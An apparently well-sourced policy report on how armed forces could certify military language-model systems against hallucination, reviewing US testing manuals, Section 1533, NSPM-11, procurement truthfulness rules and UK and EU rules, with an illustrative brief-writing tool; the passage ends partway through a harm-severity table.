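# Certifying Military AI Systems Against Hallucination

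## Why certify military AI against hallucination

Certifying a military AI system against hallucination would mean that, before an armed force fields the system, an authorised body formally states how often it produces false or fabricated output and that the measures against such output work. No armed force is publicly known to run such a scheme. Frunzeti, Tomoiagă and Coșereanu, a retired general and two engineer colonels at the Academy of Romanian Scientists, recommend in *Effects of AI Hallucinations on Military Systems* (2025) that certification processes include "specific testing for hallucination tendencies and mitigation measures".

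Frunzeti and colleagues propose other measures alongside the certificate. Systems would fall into risk tiers, with the strictest requirements where a hallucination could kill people or upset strategic stability. Each type of application would have a numerical limit on its hallucination rate, since current technology may not be able to eliminate hallucinations. Oversight bodies with technical staff would monitor compliance and investigate incidents. The proposal is modeled on the payment card industry's security rules and civil nuclear safety, from which it takes the principle that a standard should set the required performance and leave engineers to decide how to achieve it.

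Most of these recommendations are a single sentence long, and they leave out nearly all of the procedure. The benchmark for an acceptable hallucination rate has no number for any application. It also does not define what the rate is a percentage of, and two per cent of answers is a very different standard from two per cent of sentences or of whole reports. Frunzeti and colleagues do not specify how large a test must be, who writes the questions, who marks the answers, what would prove that a mitigation works, which body signs the certificate, or what happens to the certificate when the vendor updates the model.

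Their evidence of harm is thin too. They mention a drone that reportedly misclassified civilian infrastructure during a 2022 training exercise, but give no source for it. They also cite two well-known chatbot embarrassments, one from Google and one from Microsoft, and say that many military incidents remain classified. None of this documents a language model misleading a military staff. The case for certification rests less on a record of damage than on how many people in uniform rely on such output, what they use it for, and how much of it they can check.

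As an illustration, suppose a language model condenses field reports into 20 briefs a day for a brigade staff, with 50 checkable factual statements in each. If 1 per cent of those statements are false or unsupported, the staff receives ten bad statements a day among 990 sound ones and cannot tell them apart by their wording. Checking every statement against the field reports would take up most of the time that the tool should save. If officers check none, they are relying on the system's error rate, so someone has to have measured it.

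### What counts as a hallucination

Certification requires a single definition of hallucination. In this report, a hallucination is output presented as fact that is false, fabricated or unsupported by the source material given to the system. A claim is one checkable factual statement, and the hallucination rate is the share of delivered claims that are hallucinated on a specified task under specified conditions.

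Hallucinations come in three kinds. Suppose a patrol reports that four trucks crossed a bridge heading north at 06:10, and the brief writer condenses the report.

- The brief has the trucks heading south. This contradicts the source.
- The brief has the trucks carrying ammunition. The patrol reported nothing about cargo, so the model has added something the source does not contain. It may even be true.
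- The brief assigns the trucks to a logistics regiment that does not exist, or cites a second patrol report that nobody filed. The model has invented an entity.

The difference affects what a marker needs to grade the test. A marker can find the contradiction and the added cargo using only the patrol report. The marker can also see that the phantom regiment is absent from that report, but needs a list of enemy units to establish that the regiment doesn't exist, and a message log to establish the same for the phantom report. Invention is the main worry when a model answers from memory, without a source document. An officer who asks a chatbot for the range of an obscure missile may get a precise figure for a weapon nobody ever built, partly because common ways of training and scoring models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

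When a system works from supplied documents, testers check its output for hallucination against those documents. If a patrol reports four trucks when there were six, a brief that repeats the patrol's number is wrong, but the error came from the intelligence and is not a hallucination. Omissions are not hallucinations either. A brief that leaves out the trucks may be useless or dangerous, but it contains no false claim about them, so testers have to measure completeness separately.

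### Whether image errors belong in the count

Frunzeti and colleagues use "hallucination" much more broadly. Besides fabricated information, they include wrong predictions (an attack forecast where none is planned), false positives (a civilian vehicle flagged as a military target) and false negatives (a camouflaged position that a reconnaissance system misses). The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines the term more narrowly in its glossary as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

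The choice determines what a tester does. To test an image classifier, analysts and the system each label the same set of pictures, and the tester compares their labels. Each object has a correct label from a short list. The comparison yields two standard measures, both defined in the manual. Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. Raising the confidence required for an alarm usually improves precision but lowers recall.

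Text has no short list of right answers, so the tester must break each brief into claims and decide whether the source supports each one. The hallucination rate is a share of the claims delivered, so it does not count missed targets, such as a tank that the system overlooks and makes no claim about.

According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, the US targeting platform Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in 2024 evaluations, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Because this result measures object recognition in imagery, it does not indicate how faithfully a language model on the same platform summarises a document. Averaging the two kinds of result would not accurately describe performance on either task.

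There is a reasonable case for the broad sense. A commander who acts on a false target report suffers the same consequences whichever component produced it, and the components pass their outputs to one another. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a former Maven technology chief who described language models taking in thousands of detections from image classifiers and looking for patterns over time. If a classifier mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, a language model can repeat the error in confident prose, and a certificate that didn't cover classifiers would miss it.

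But that is a reason to test both the classifier and the language model and record which of them failed, not to give both failures one name. The broad sense also creates a practical danger. The Department of Defense manual treats supervised learning, the technique behind most image classifiers, as the most mature area for operational testing, and it leaves out generative AI. An authority that accepted the broad definition could base a hallucination certificate on image tests it already knows how to run and leave the text unexamined. The narrower sense is the better basis for a certificate, and this report uses "hallucination" only in that sense from here on.

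### Secure is not the same as truthful

Armed forces already approve AI systems in several ways, and the terms they use are easy to confuse. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. The War Department (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, said in its launch release that every tool on the platform was "certified" for controlled unclassified information and Impact Level 5, and therefore "secure for operational use". Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Impact Level 5 is the highest authorisation for computing environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, called two later additions to the platform "accredited" at the same level.

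One outlet writes "accredited" where the department writes "certified", but both words refer to the same judgement, that the system protects the data people put into it. A chatbot could meet that standard and still misreport every document it is given.

Four terms need keeping apart, and the chatbot can serve for each.

Test and evaluation produces evidence. Testers would have staff officers use the chatbot for realistic work and measure what happens. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testing determines whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and, where it applies, lethal. The resulting report informs somebody's decision but does not itself approve anything.

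In the manual, accreditation applies to the models and simulations that testers use. If testers fed the chatbot traffic from a simulated headquarters, the department would first have to accept that simulation as a suitable substitute for a real one. MeriTalk uses the word more loosely, as is common, to refer to data security.

Authority to operate is the official decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. A single authorisation can take twelve to eighteen months, according to War on the Rocks. It determines which network may host the chatbot and which data the chatbot may access.

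Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use, so its meaning depends on those requirements. "Certified for Impact Level 5" means that a system meets security requirements. A certificate against hallucination would need a different kind of requirement, for example that no more than one claim in a hundred lacks support when the chatbot summarises field reports (again an illustrative figure). The manual mentions certifications in only one sentence, which makes the program manager responsible for completing the required ones and refers to other documents for the procedure.

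The GenAI.mil launch release said that the Gemini chatbot's outputs are reliable because it retrieves documents and has access to Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The release gave no hallucination rate with or without these features, and described no test. When ChatGPT joined the platform in August 2026, its approval followed "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testing is useful, but it does not measure how often a model hallucinates.

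### Language models already in military use

GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By the end of August 2026, the department's count exceeded 1.7 million, out of more than three million personnel, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The count includes anyone who has used the platform at least once, so it is weak evidence of daily reliance. But a January memorandum made the platform the mandated generative AI tool for this class of data in the Navy and Marine Corps, and gave commands until 30 April to move to it. Users can choose between Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

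Much of the work is clerical. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists summarising policy documents, drafting contracting material and generating internal reports. Some of it is close to what the brief writer does. A Pentagon task force built a "Spot Report Agent" for the White House's football World Cup team. The task force's leader said in November 2026 that the tool had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The account includes no error rate for the reports from before or after the change.

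These numbers also bear on the main objection to certification, which is that it causes delay. War on the Rocks has published the counterargument that testing speeds adoption, because operators bypass systems they do not trust and commanders field systems that have passed a test they believe in. That is plausible for combat units, but GenAI.mil does not fit this argument well. Well over a million people tried the platform after a launch announcement that gave no hallucination figure. Missing tests do not seem to keep users away, which is arguably a stronger reason to require them than faster adoption.

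The stakes are higher on the Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite imagery, drone video, signals intelligence and documents in one interface. CSIS estimated that it had roughly 80,000 users in 2026, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Anthropic's Claude supplied its language model functions. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and Central Command confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

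Sources disagree about what Claude itself did there. The Washington Post's sources, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, described Maven "powered by Claude" suggesting hundreds of targets, issuing coordinates and ranking targets by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) partly contradicts this, describing Claude as an add-on that helped coordinate other modules, somewhat like a sophisticated interface, but did not directly recommend targets. Nobody outside the programme can settle the matter from published material. A certifier would need to establish Claude's role first, because an error in rewording another module's output has very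 different consequences from an error in drafting a legal justification.

MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a department spokesperson confirmed the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, after a dispute over the limits the company set on military use. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that, according to Palantir's technology chief, models from xAI, OpenAI and Google have replaced Claude, along with openly published ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. A hallucination rate measured on Claude would not apply to any of them.

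On 28 February, during the campaign, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The strike comes up in almost every discussion of AI error in war, but it should not be classed as a hallucination. US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noted changes there as early as 2019, but in a system unconnected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry. Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir has replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software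 was at fault.

The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. No public evidence suggests that the output was fabricated. A system that accurately repeats an outdated record has not hallucinated, so certifying that it had a low hallucination rate would not have caught this error. A carelessly worded certificate might even have done harm, by giving people who already expected the software to catch bad intelligence another reason not to check for it themselves.

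## What current military approval rules require and leave out

If the US Army bought the brief writer in late 2026, the purchase would come under a testing manual, an act of Congress, a presidential memorandum and, depending on how lawyers classified the system, a procurement clause about truthful AI. None of them limits the system's hallucination rate or requires anyone to measure it. Several come close enough to doing so that a certification scheme could build on them.

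### The testing manuals stop short of language models

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires testing to continue after a system enters service. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. The manual lists data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and hallucinations as examples. Testers must identify test cases for such conditions and decide which matter most.

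The manual requires test plans to cover hallucinations, but it excludes generative AI systems, which are the most prone to them, until test procedures for those systems mature. The requirement might still have some effect on a mixed system, such as a targeting platform whose image classifiers are in scope but whose language model is not. The manual contains no instructions for testing the excluded part of such a system.

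Lifting the exclusion would not be enough, because the clause treats hallucination as a result of unusual conditions. Language models also hallucinate under normal conditions. The brief writer could wrongly report that the four trucks were heading south on a quiet morning, even when working from a clearly written patrol report. Test cases at the edge of the system's normal range would show how it fails under stress, but the staff would depend mostly on its error rate for ordinary reports. The clause does not require that rate to be measured or limited.

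Much of the rest of the manual would suit a language model well. Testers must evaluate the model with its surrounding system and users, including whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour, and must assess the consequences of errors. The test strategy must include a model card (a short document describing a model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance) and a plan for spotting changes that require new tests. Testers also support a way to return a fielded system to an earlier version if performance drops. The manual requires an independent test set that the developer never sees. The classifier measures would need replacing, but the manual already lets each programme add its own measures.

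Access to the model is a harder problem. The manual tells test organisations to seek the developer's training data, training methods, model architecture and trained parameters through the contract. A company that builds a classifier for the army can hand these over, but one that sells the army the same chatbot it sells to millions of civilians has strong commercial reasons to refuse. Federal procurement policy partly supports refusal. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive data such as model weights (the trained parameters). An updated manual would probably have to accept testing without access to the model's internals. This would matter little for measuring a hallucination rate, which requires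 only the field reports that go into the model and the briefs that come out.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. It came out two months after the manual and also leaves the testing of generative AI to later releases. Programmes are not required to follow it. It includes six pages on how test teams can support accreditation and certification, with a table that matches certification needs to the problems machine learning raises.

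The guidebook is most useful for explaining why AI is hard to certify. A model's outputs are unpredictable, a small change in the input can alter them, its workings are often opaque, and its configuration changes quickly. According to the guidebook, these factors make it harder for test teams to generalise from particular tests. A certificate depends on generalising from the claims that testers marked to the claims in next month's briefs. One of the guidebook's remedies is to involve testers while developers are still refining the model. An army that buys a finished commercial model can't do this for the model, but it can for the retrieval software, instructions and filters that a contractor builds around it.

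### What Congress has ordered

The most promising US rule is Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. It took effect on 18 December 2025 and directs the secretary of defense to set up a cross-functional team, under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

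The act lists what the framework has to contain:

- performance standards for models
- requirements for documenting how developers built them
- test procedures
- compliance with ethical principles
- methods of assessment, and time periods for validating models
- security requirements
- procedures for accepting assessments by other federal agencies.

The list doesn't include hallucination or accuracy. The team could put a hallucination rate under the performance standards, but the act doesn't require it to. The item on time periods could be used to set an expiry date for a certificate. The item on other agencies' assessments saves work but is risky, because a civilian agency's result for summarising benefit claims would be a poor guide to how well a system handles a brigade's field reports.

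The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each model's eventual use, and set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses. This is close to the risk tiers that Frunzeti and colleagues propose. An official therefore has to approve the use as well as the model, which would also be necessary for a hallucination certificate.

The team's membership is a weakness. The act requires members from the offices responsible for information technology, AI, research and acquisition, across the services and the combatant commands. It doesn't name the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the testing manual and is the department's main independent tester. The secretary may add other offices, but unless the testing office is included, the framework would come largely from people whose job is to buy and deploy AI systems.

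The secretary must then assess every "major artificial intelligence system" against the framework. A deployed system counts as major if it meets three conditions.

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact, or whose compromise would seriously harm operations, assets or people.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or any other departmental function, down to human resources.

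GenAI.mil easily meets the second condition. The brief writer does not, because a brigade staff has far fewer than 500 people. It would qualify if several brigades adopted it, or perhaps if everyone who read its briefs counted as a user, which the act does not define. The number of users is a poor measure of the harm a system could do. A language model that helps forty officers in one operations centre choose targets could escape the compulsory assessment that a chatbot for travel claims might have to undergo. The department's guidelines for evaluating new models should also cover small systems, but the act sets no deadline for assessing those systems individually.

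The act also sets no penalty for failing an assessment, and it does not bar the department from fielding a system that has failed or is still waiting to be assessed. The secretary has to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each milestone, so a failure could become politically awkward, but the briefings need not be public. A certification scheme would also need a rule against fielding uncertified systems. Congress may yet change the section, as the 2027 authorisation act was still under negotiation when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared.

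The same 2026 act sets separate requirements for intelligence agencies. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, covering performance and trustworthiness among other qualities. The community's AI policies must also apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified networks. The section's open-ended list of common uses includes machine translation, object detection and object recognition, but does not mention summarising reports. The standards apply only within the intelligence community, so they would not cover a brigade's operations staff.

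### Pressure to field models faster

Three weeks after Section 1533 became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with the opposite emphasis, on fielding AI quickly. His memorandum of 9 January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force built around seven flagship projects. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for programme managers by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, discusses the memorandum's "AI Model Parity" requirement alongside the new act. Under this requirement, the department should be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a strategy of experimenting rapidly with leading commercial models and removing "bureaucratic barriers".

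The strategy classifies authorities to operate, test and evaluation, and contracting processes as "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy, argues that this makes governance an exception that programmes can negotiate, rather than a baseline.

The testing manual is departmental policy, so the board could waive a hallucination test that existed only there, even after the department extended the manual to generative AI. The board cannot waive Section 1533, because it is statute. But the framework that the team writes will contain most of the section's substance, and the department may be able to treat particular tests in the framework as policy that the board can waive. A certification requirement would be much safer from waiver in the text of an act.

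A hallucination test would fit into the thirty days if the field reports, the marking rules and the markers were ready before the new model came out. The brief writer delivers 1,000 claims a day. If a marker needs three minutes to check a claim against the field reports, a week's output takes 350 hours to mark, which is just under three weeks' work for three people working full time. (These figures, like the others for the brief writer, are illustrative.) The army would run out of time if it started collecting reports on release day. The parity requirement therefore strengthens the case for a standing test that officials can run on each new model.

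A new model may also hallucinate less than the one it replaces, which is a reason to approve it quickly, since delay would leave staff with the worse tool. But the army would need to test both models on the same reports to know which was better. A general improvement across many tasks would not be enough evidence, because a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at sticking to the facts in a patrol report.

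The strategy makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion in procurement but doesn't define it. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that she expects the vague criterion to lead to bid protests. Mark Dalton accepts in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* that military AI needs factually accurate outputs, but argues that objectivity is far harder to define and measure than the directive suggests. He asks what it would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions, a question that may have no good answer. The question is fairly simple to answer for the brief writer, because a marker can check whether the brief represents the patrol report accurately.

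Tillipman also warned about the strategy's requirement that vendors accept contract terms permitting "any lawful use" of their models. She said that when this is the standard term, the government must justify adding oversight, which affects audit rights and testing obligations in every AI procurement. A programme that wanted the right to test each new version of the brief writer's model would have to argue for including it in its contract.

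The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives testing more weight, at least on paper. It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It repeats the demand for speed and asks agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". But one of its four pillars is assurance, under which agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. It does not mention truthfulness or hallucination, so a hallucination limit would fall under that definition only if someone wrote it into the system's requirements.

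The order directs the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days. These must include methods for "conformity verification", which means checking that a system meets stated requirements. This is the closest language to certification in current US rules. The choice of the National Security Agency, whose expertise is in codes and computer security, suggests that the methods would emphasize security. The order calls for the methods to be submitted to two White House offices for review and published only "where appropriate" and at suitable levels of classification. They could therefore be used without outsiders ever seeing them, and a vendor or an allied army might be unable to learn whether they cover hallucination.

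| Due date | What is due | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Cross-functional team in place | Section 1533 |
| 3 September 2026 | Update of the directive on autonomous weapons; governance policy for AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October 2026 | Procurement changes to bring in new models quickly; standard test methods ready for review | NSPM-11 |
| 1 January 2027 | Organisations named to lead on each area of AI use | Section 1533 |
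| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework complete | Section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | All major AI systems assessed | Section 1533 |

The faster procurement process and the test methods are both due in October 2026, but the memorandum does not require the test methods to be ready before the faster process begins. The assessment framework is due eight months later. A language model that entered service when the January strategy came out could be in use for almost two years before its mandatory assessment was due.

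The memorandum would directly help a certifier by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor could then not quietly replace the model whose hallucination rate a certificate records. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), expect contract requirements to follow from all four of the memorandum's pillars. The memorandum also directs agency heads to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

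### A contractual duty to be truthful

A truthfulness requirement has already reached defence contracts through a dispute about political bias. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for language models that agencies buy, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". The second requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Vought turned the order into procurement rules in December 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, who directs defence pricing and contracting policy, then issued guidance for the Pentagon's own buyers on 20 October 2026.

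Tenaglia's guidance includes three templates. Officials use one to choose what a vendor must disclose, another to tell bidders what to submit, and the third to write the duties into the contract. He described compliance as mandatory but allowed each part of the department to adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

What a vendor must document depends on the level of disclosure. Under Vought's rules, agencies have to request at least four things:

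- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a channel for complaints about outputs that break the principles.

If the planned use calls for more, an agency may ask what the developer did in training that affects the "factuality and grounding" of outputs, and what standing instructions the model has for cases where the evidence is incomplete. It may also ask for benchmark scores on honesty or accuracy, and for product features that make the model cite its sources. These items cover much of what a certifier would want to know about mitigations, but all of them are optional. The evidence also comes from the vendor's own tests, on tasks the vendor chose.

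Many vendors will know only part of the answer. For example, a small contractor that builds the brief writer on another company's model can describe its own instructions and filters, but must rely on the developer's account of the training. Vought's memorandum therefore advises agencies to expect more information from sources closer to the developer. Measuring the finished product's hallucination rate does not require information from the developer.

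Enforcement begins when a contractor receives written notice of an apparently noncompliant output. The contractor then has 15 business days to respond, MeriTalk reports. The duties are material terms of the contract, so the department has grounds to act if the contractor fails to take the required corrective action. At the illustrative rate of ten hallucinated claims a day, the brief writer would deliver another 210 during those three weeks.

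The procedure suits faults that a developer can find and correct, such as refusing to name a historical figure or repeating a political slogan. It is less suited to hallucination, because every current language model makes some false statements and correcting one does little to prevent the next. A literal reading of a duty to be truthful would put all vendors in breach from the first day, while a generous reading would put none in breach, since any vendor can show that its model usually tells the truth. Separating acceptable models from unacceptable ones requires a numerical threshold, which the guidance does not supply. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a related concern that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and deter smaller contractors from bidding.

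Vought's requirements do not apply to national security systems, although he encourages agencies to follow them there as far as practicable. Federal law defines such systems to include those used for intelligence, for the command and control of forces, and for directly fulfilling military missions, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll. The duty of truthfulness therefore covers a chatbot that drafts contracting material but very likely exempts the brief writer, which reports enemy positions to a brigade staff, even though a false statement there would do more harm.

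Vought's own example shows that truth-seeking is relevant to the brief writer. He writes in his memorandum that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents for a security operations centre, which is almost the same job. An army could follow his encouragement and put the clause in the brief writer's contract, adding a hallucination limit and a test method. But it shouldn't rely on the memorandum for long, because the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, three weeks before the Section 1533 assessments are due, unless the budget office extends it.

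The Pentagon has a stricter rule for AI-generated computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction on software development, which took effect on 8 September 2026, treats such code as unverified input. Reviewers must examine it for logical errors and subtle bugs before it joins a codebase, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. None of the rules described so far requires a person to check what a language model writes about enemy positions.

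Applying the code rule to briefs would take a lot of work, though. Programmers can run automated tests on code, and they review each change once, however often the program runs. Every brief is new, so a measured error rate has to replace some of the line-by-line review that code gets.

### Rules written for weapons

Vought's memorandum refers officials with exempt systems to other policies, including DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing to show that a weapon works as intended against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive and yearly reviews after that.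 Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

The directive's structure is worth copying because it requires test evidence before a system can be fielded and names the officials who decide. But it covers too narrow a class of systems to help with most language models. The brief writer falls outside the usual meaning of an autonomous weapon because it neither selects targets nor fires at them. So does a platform that recommends targets to an officer who decides whether to strike, even if the officer has only seconds to consider each recommendation. A false sentence in a brief can therefore lead to a strike even when no system covered by the directive is involved.

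International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each state party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Each state carries out its own reviews, and the protocol does not require it to publish them.

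Lawyers disagree about whether software that informs a decision to attack counts as a means or method of warfare. The case for counting it is strongest for a model that proposes targets, because its output affects who is attacked, and weak for one that summarizes reports. Even a full legal review would assess whether forces can use the system lawfully, for instance whether they can direct it at military targets and spare civilians, rather than whether it is reliable enough to certify. An error rate matters to the legal judgement, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets no threshold, so a system could pass while making far more false statements than a staff could tolerate.

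### Britain and the European Union

Britain's approach is broader. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive on how its teams should develop, buy and use AI. The directive is not limited to weapons or to particular techniques, so it does not exclude language models. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under the principle of reliability, a system must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry must keep testing it as it changes or moves to new settings.

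That wording could clearly accommodate a hallucination rate. A British team responsible for the brief writer could declare an acceptable limit of one unsupported claim in a hundred. The principle does not require this measure, so two teams could choose different ones for nearly identical tools. British policy therefore covers more than the American manual but goes little further in setting numerical limits.

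The European Union has the most explicit accuracy rule of the three. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for users. But the act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company supplies them. The provider of a brief writer built only for a European army would therefore not have to declare its accuracy under the act.

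The exclusion depends on purpose, so the act still covers a product sold for civilian purposes even if an army also buys it. But the declaration would cover only the product's accuracy on civilian tasks. The exclusion does not stop a defence ministry from requiring vendors, as a condition of purchase, to declare an accuracy figure measured on the army's own field reports.

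## Setting the use, the harm and the acceptable error rate

A certificate against hallucination has to name a use, because the same language model can be safe for drafting memos and unsafe for summarising intelligence, even if it hallucinates equally often in both. An officer who asks for a memo about parking permits already knows the facts and will probably notice a wrong date, but one who reads an intelligence summary usually hasn't seen the reports behind it, so is less likely to notice an error.

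Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that whether a military AI system's 5 per cent error rate in ideal conditions is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. A single hallucination rate for the language models in Maven would mean very little, because the platform has many uses. The models help users analyse documents they upload and search a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies, according to Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed. The former Maven technology chief also described such models helping analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

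Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf and West conclude that success on puzzles or generic tasks can't establish that a model is fit for intelligence gathering or target acquisition.

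### Writing the use statement

The use statement in the certificate specifies what the system may do, for whom, with what material and for what purpose. For the brief writer, it could read as follows.

- Task: condense field reports from the past 12 hours into short briefs, with every claim traceable to a numbered report.
- Users: trained watch officers in the brigade's intelligence and operations sections, who have the original reports open beside the brief.
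- Inputs: typed reports in English and in the army's standard format. Intercepts, machine translations and images are outside the certificate.
- What happens to the output: a watch officer reviews each brief, and the staff then uses it to follow the situation and decide where to send patrols.
- Excluded uses: nominating targets, clearing strikes, changing the list of protected sites, answering questions from the model's memory, and feeding other software without review.

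A vague statement of the system's use, such as "summarises operational documents for staff", would let the army apply a result measured on tidy patrol reports to garbled radio transcripts.

The line about users matters because it shows how easily someone can check the output. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that validating a language model's output takes "a very high cognitive load" and that he was very uncomfortable with output that was difficult to validate (Washington Technology, *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks*, 2024). An officer who can click from a claim to the patrol report can check it in seconds. If the report is on another network, the officer may not check at all, so the army should treat that as a different use.

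Exclusions are the hardest part to enforce. The Pentagon's existing rules for GenAI.mil mostly restrict data. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a set of official slides, lists classified material and personal or health information as prohibited. According to the slides, users remain fully accountable for engineering and acquisition decisions and should check the model's citations against the original document. These rules suit clerical work, but restricting data doesn't stop someone from using a permitted document for a more dangerous purpose. A brief written to plan patrols can end up in a target folder an hour later. That could happen very easily on Maven, where users can go from spotting an object to ordering a strike without leaving the interface. The brief writer would need a visible marking on every brief and, preferably, a technical block on exporting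 briefs to targeting software.

### Grading the harm

The US military already grades hazards under MIL-STD-882, its standard for system safety. The current edition is the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which a commercial standards catalogue still listed as current in June 2026. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change mainly added material on civilian harm. It defined the term and added civilian harm requirements to those a programme may have to identify and write into its specifications.

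A replacement, MIL-STD-882F, has been under discussion for some time. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the current standard, according to slides presented to the NDIA, the US defence industry's main association. Although a speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning, its harm categories are still usable.

| Severity | Injury | Financial loss |
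|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
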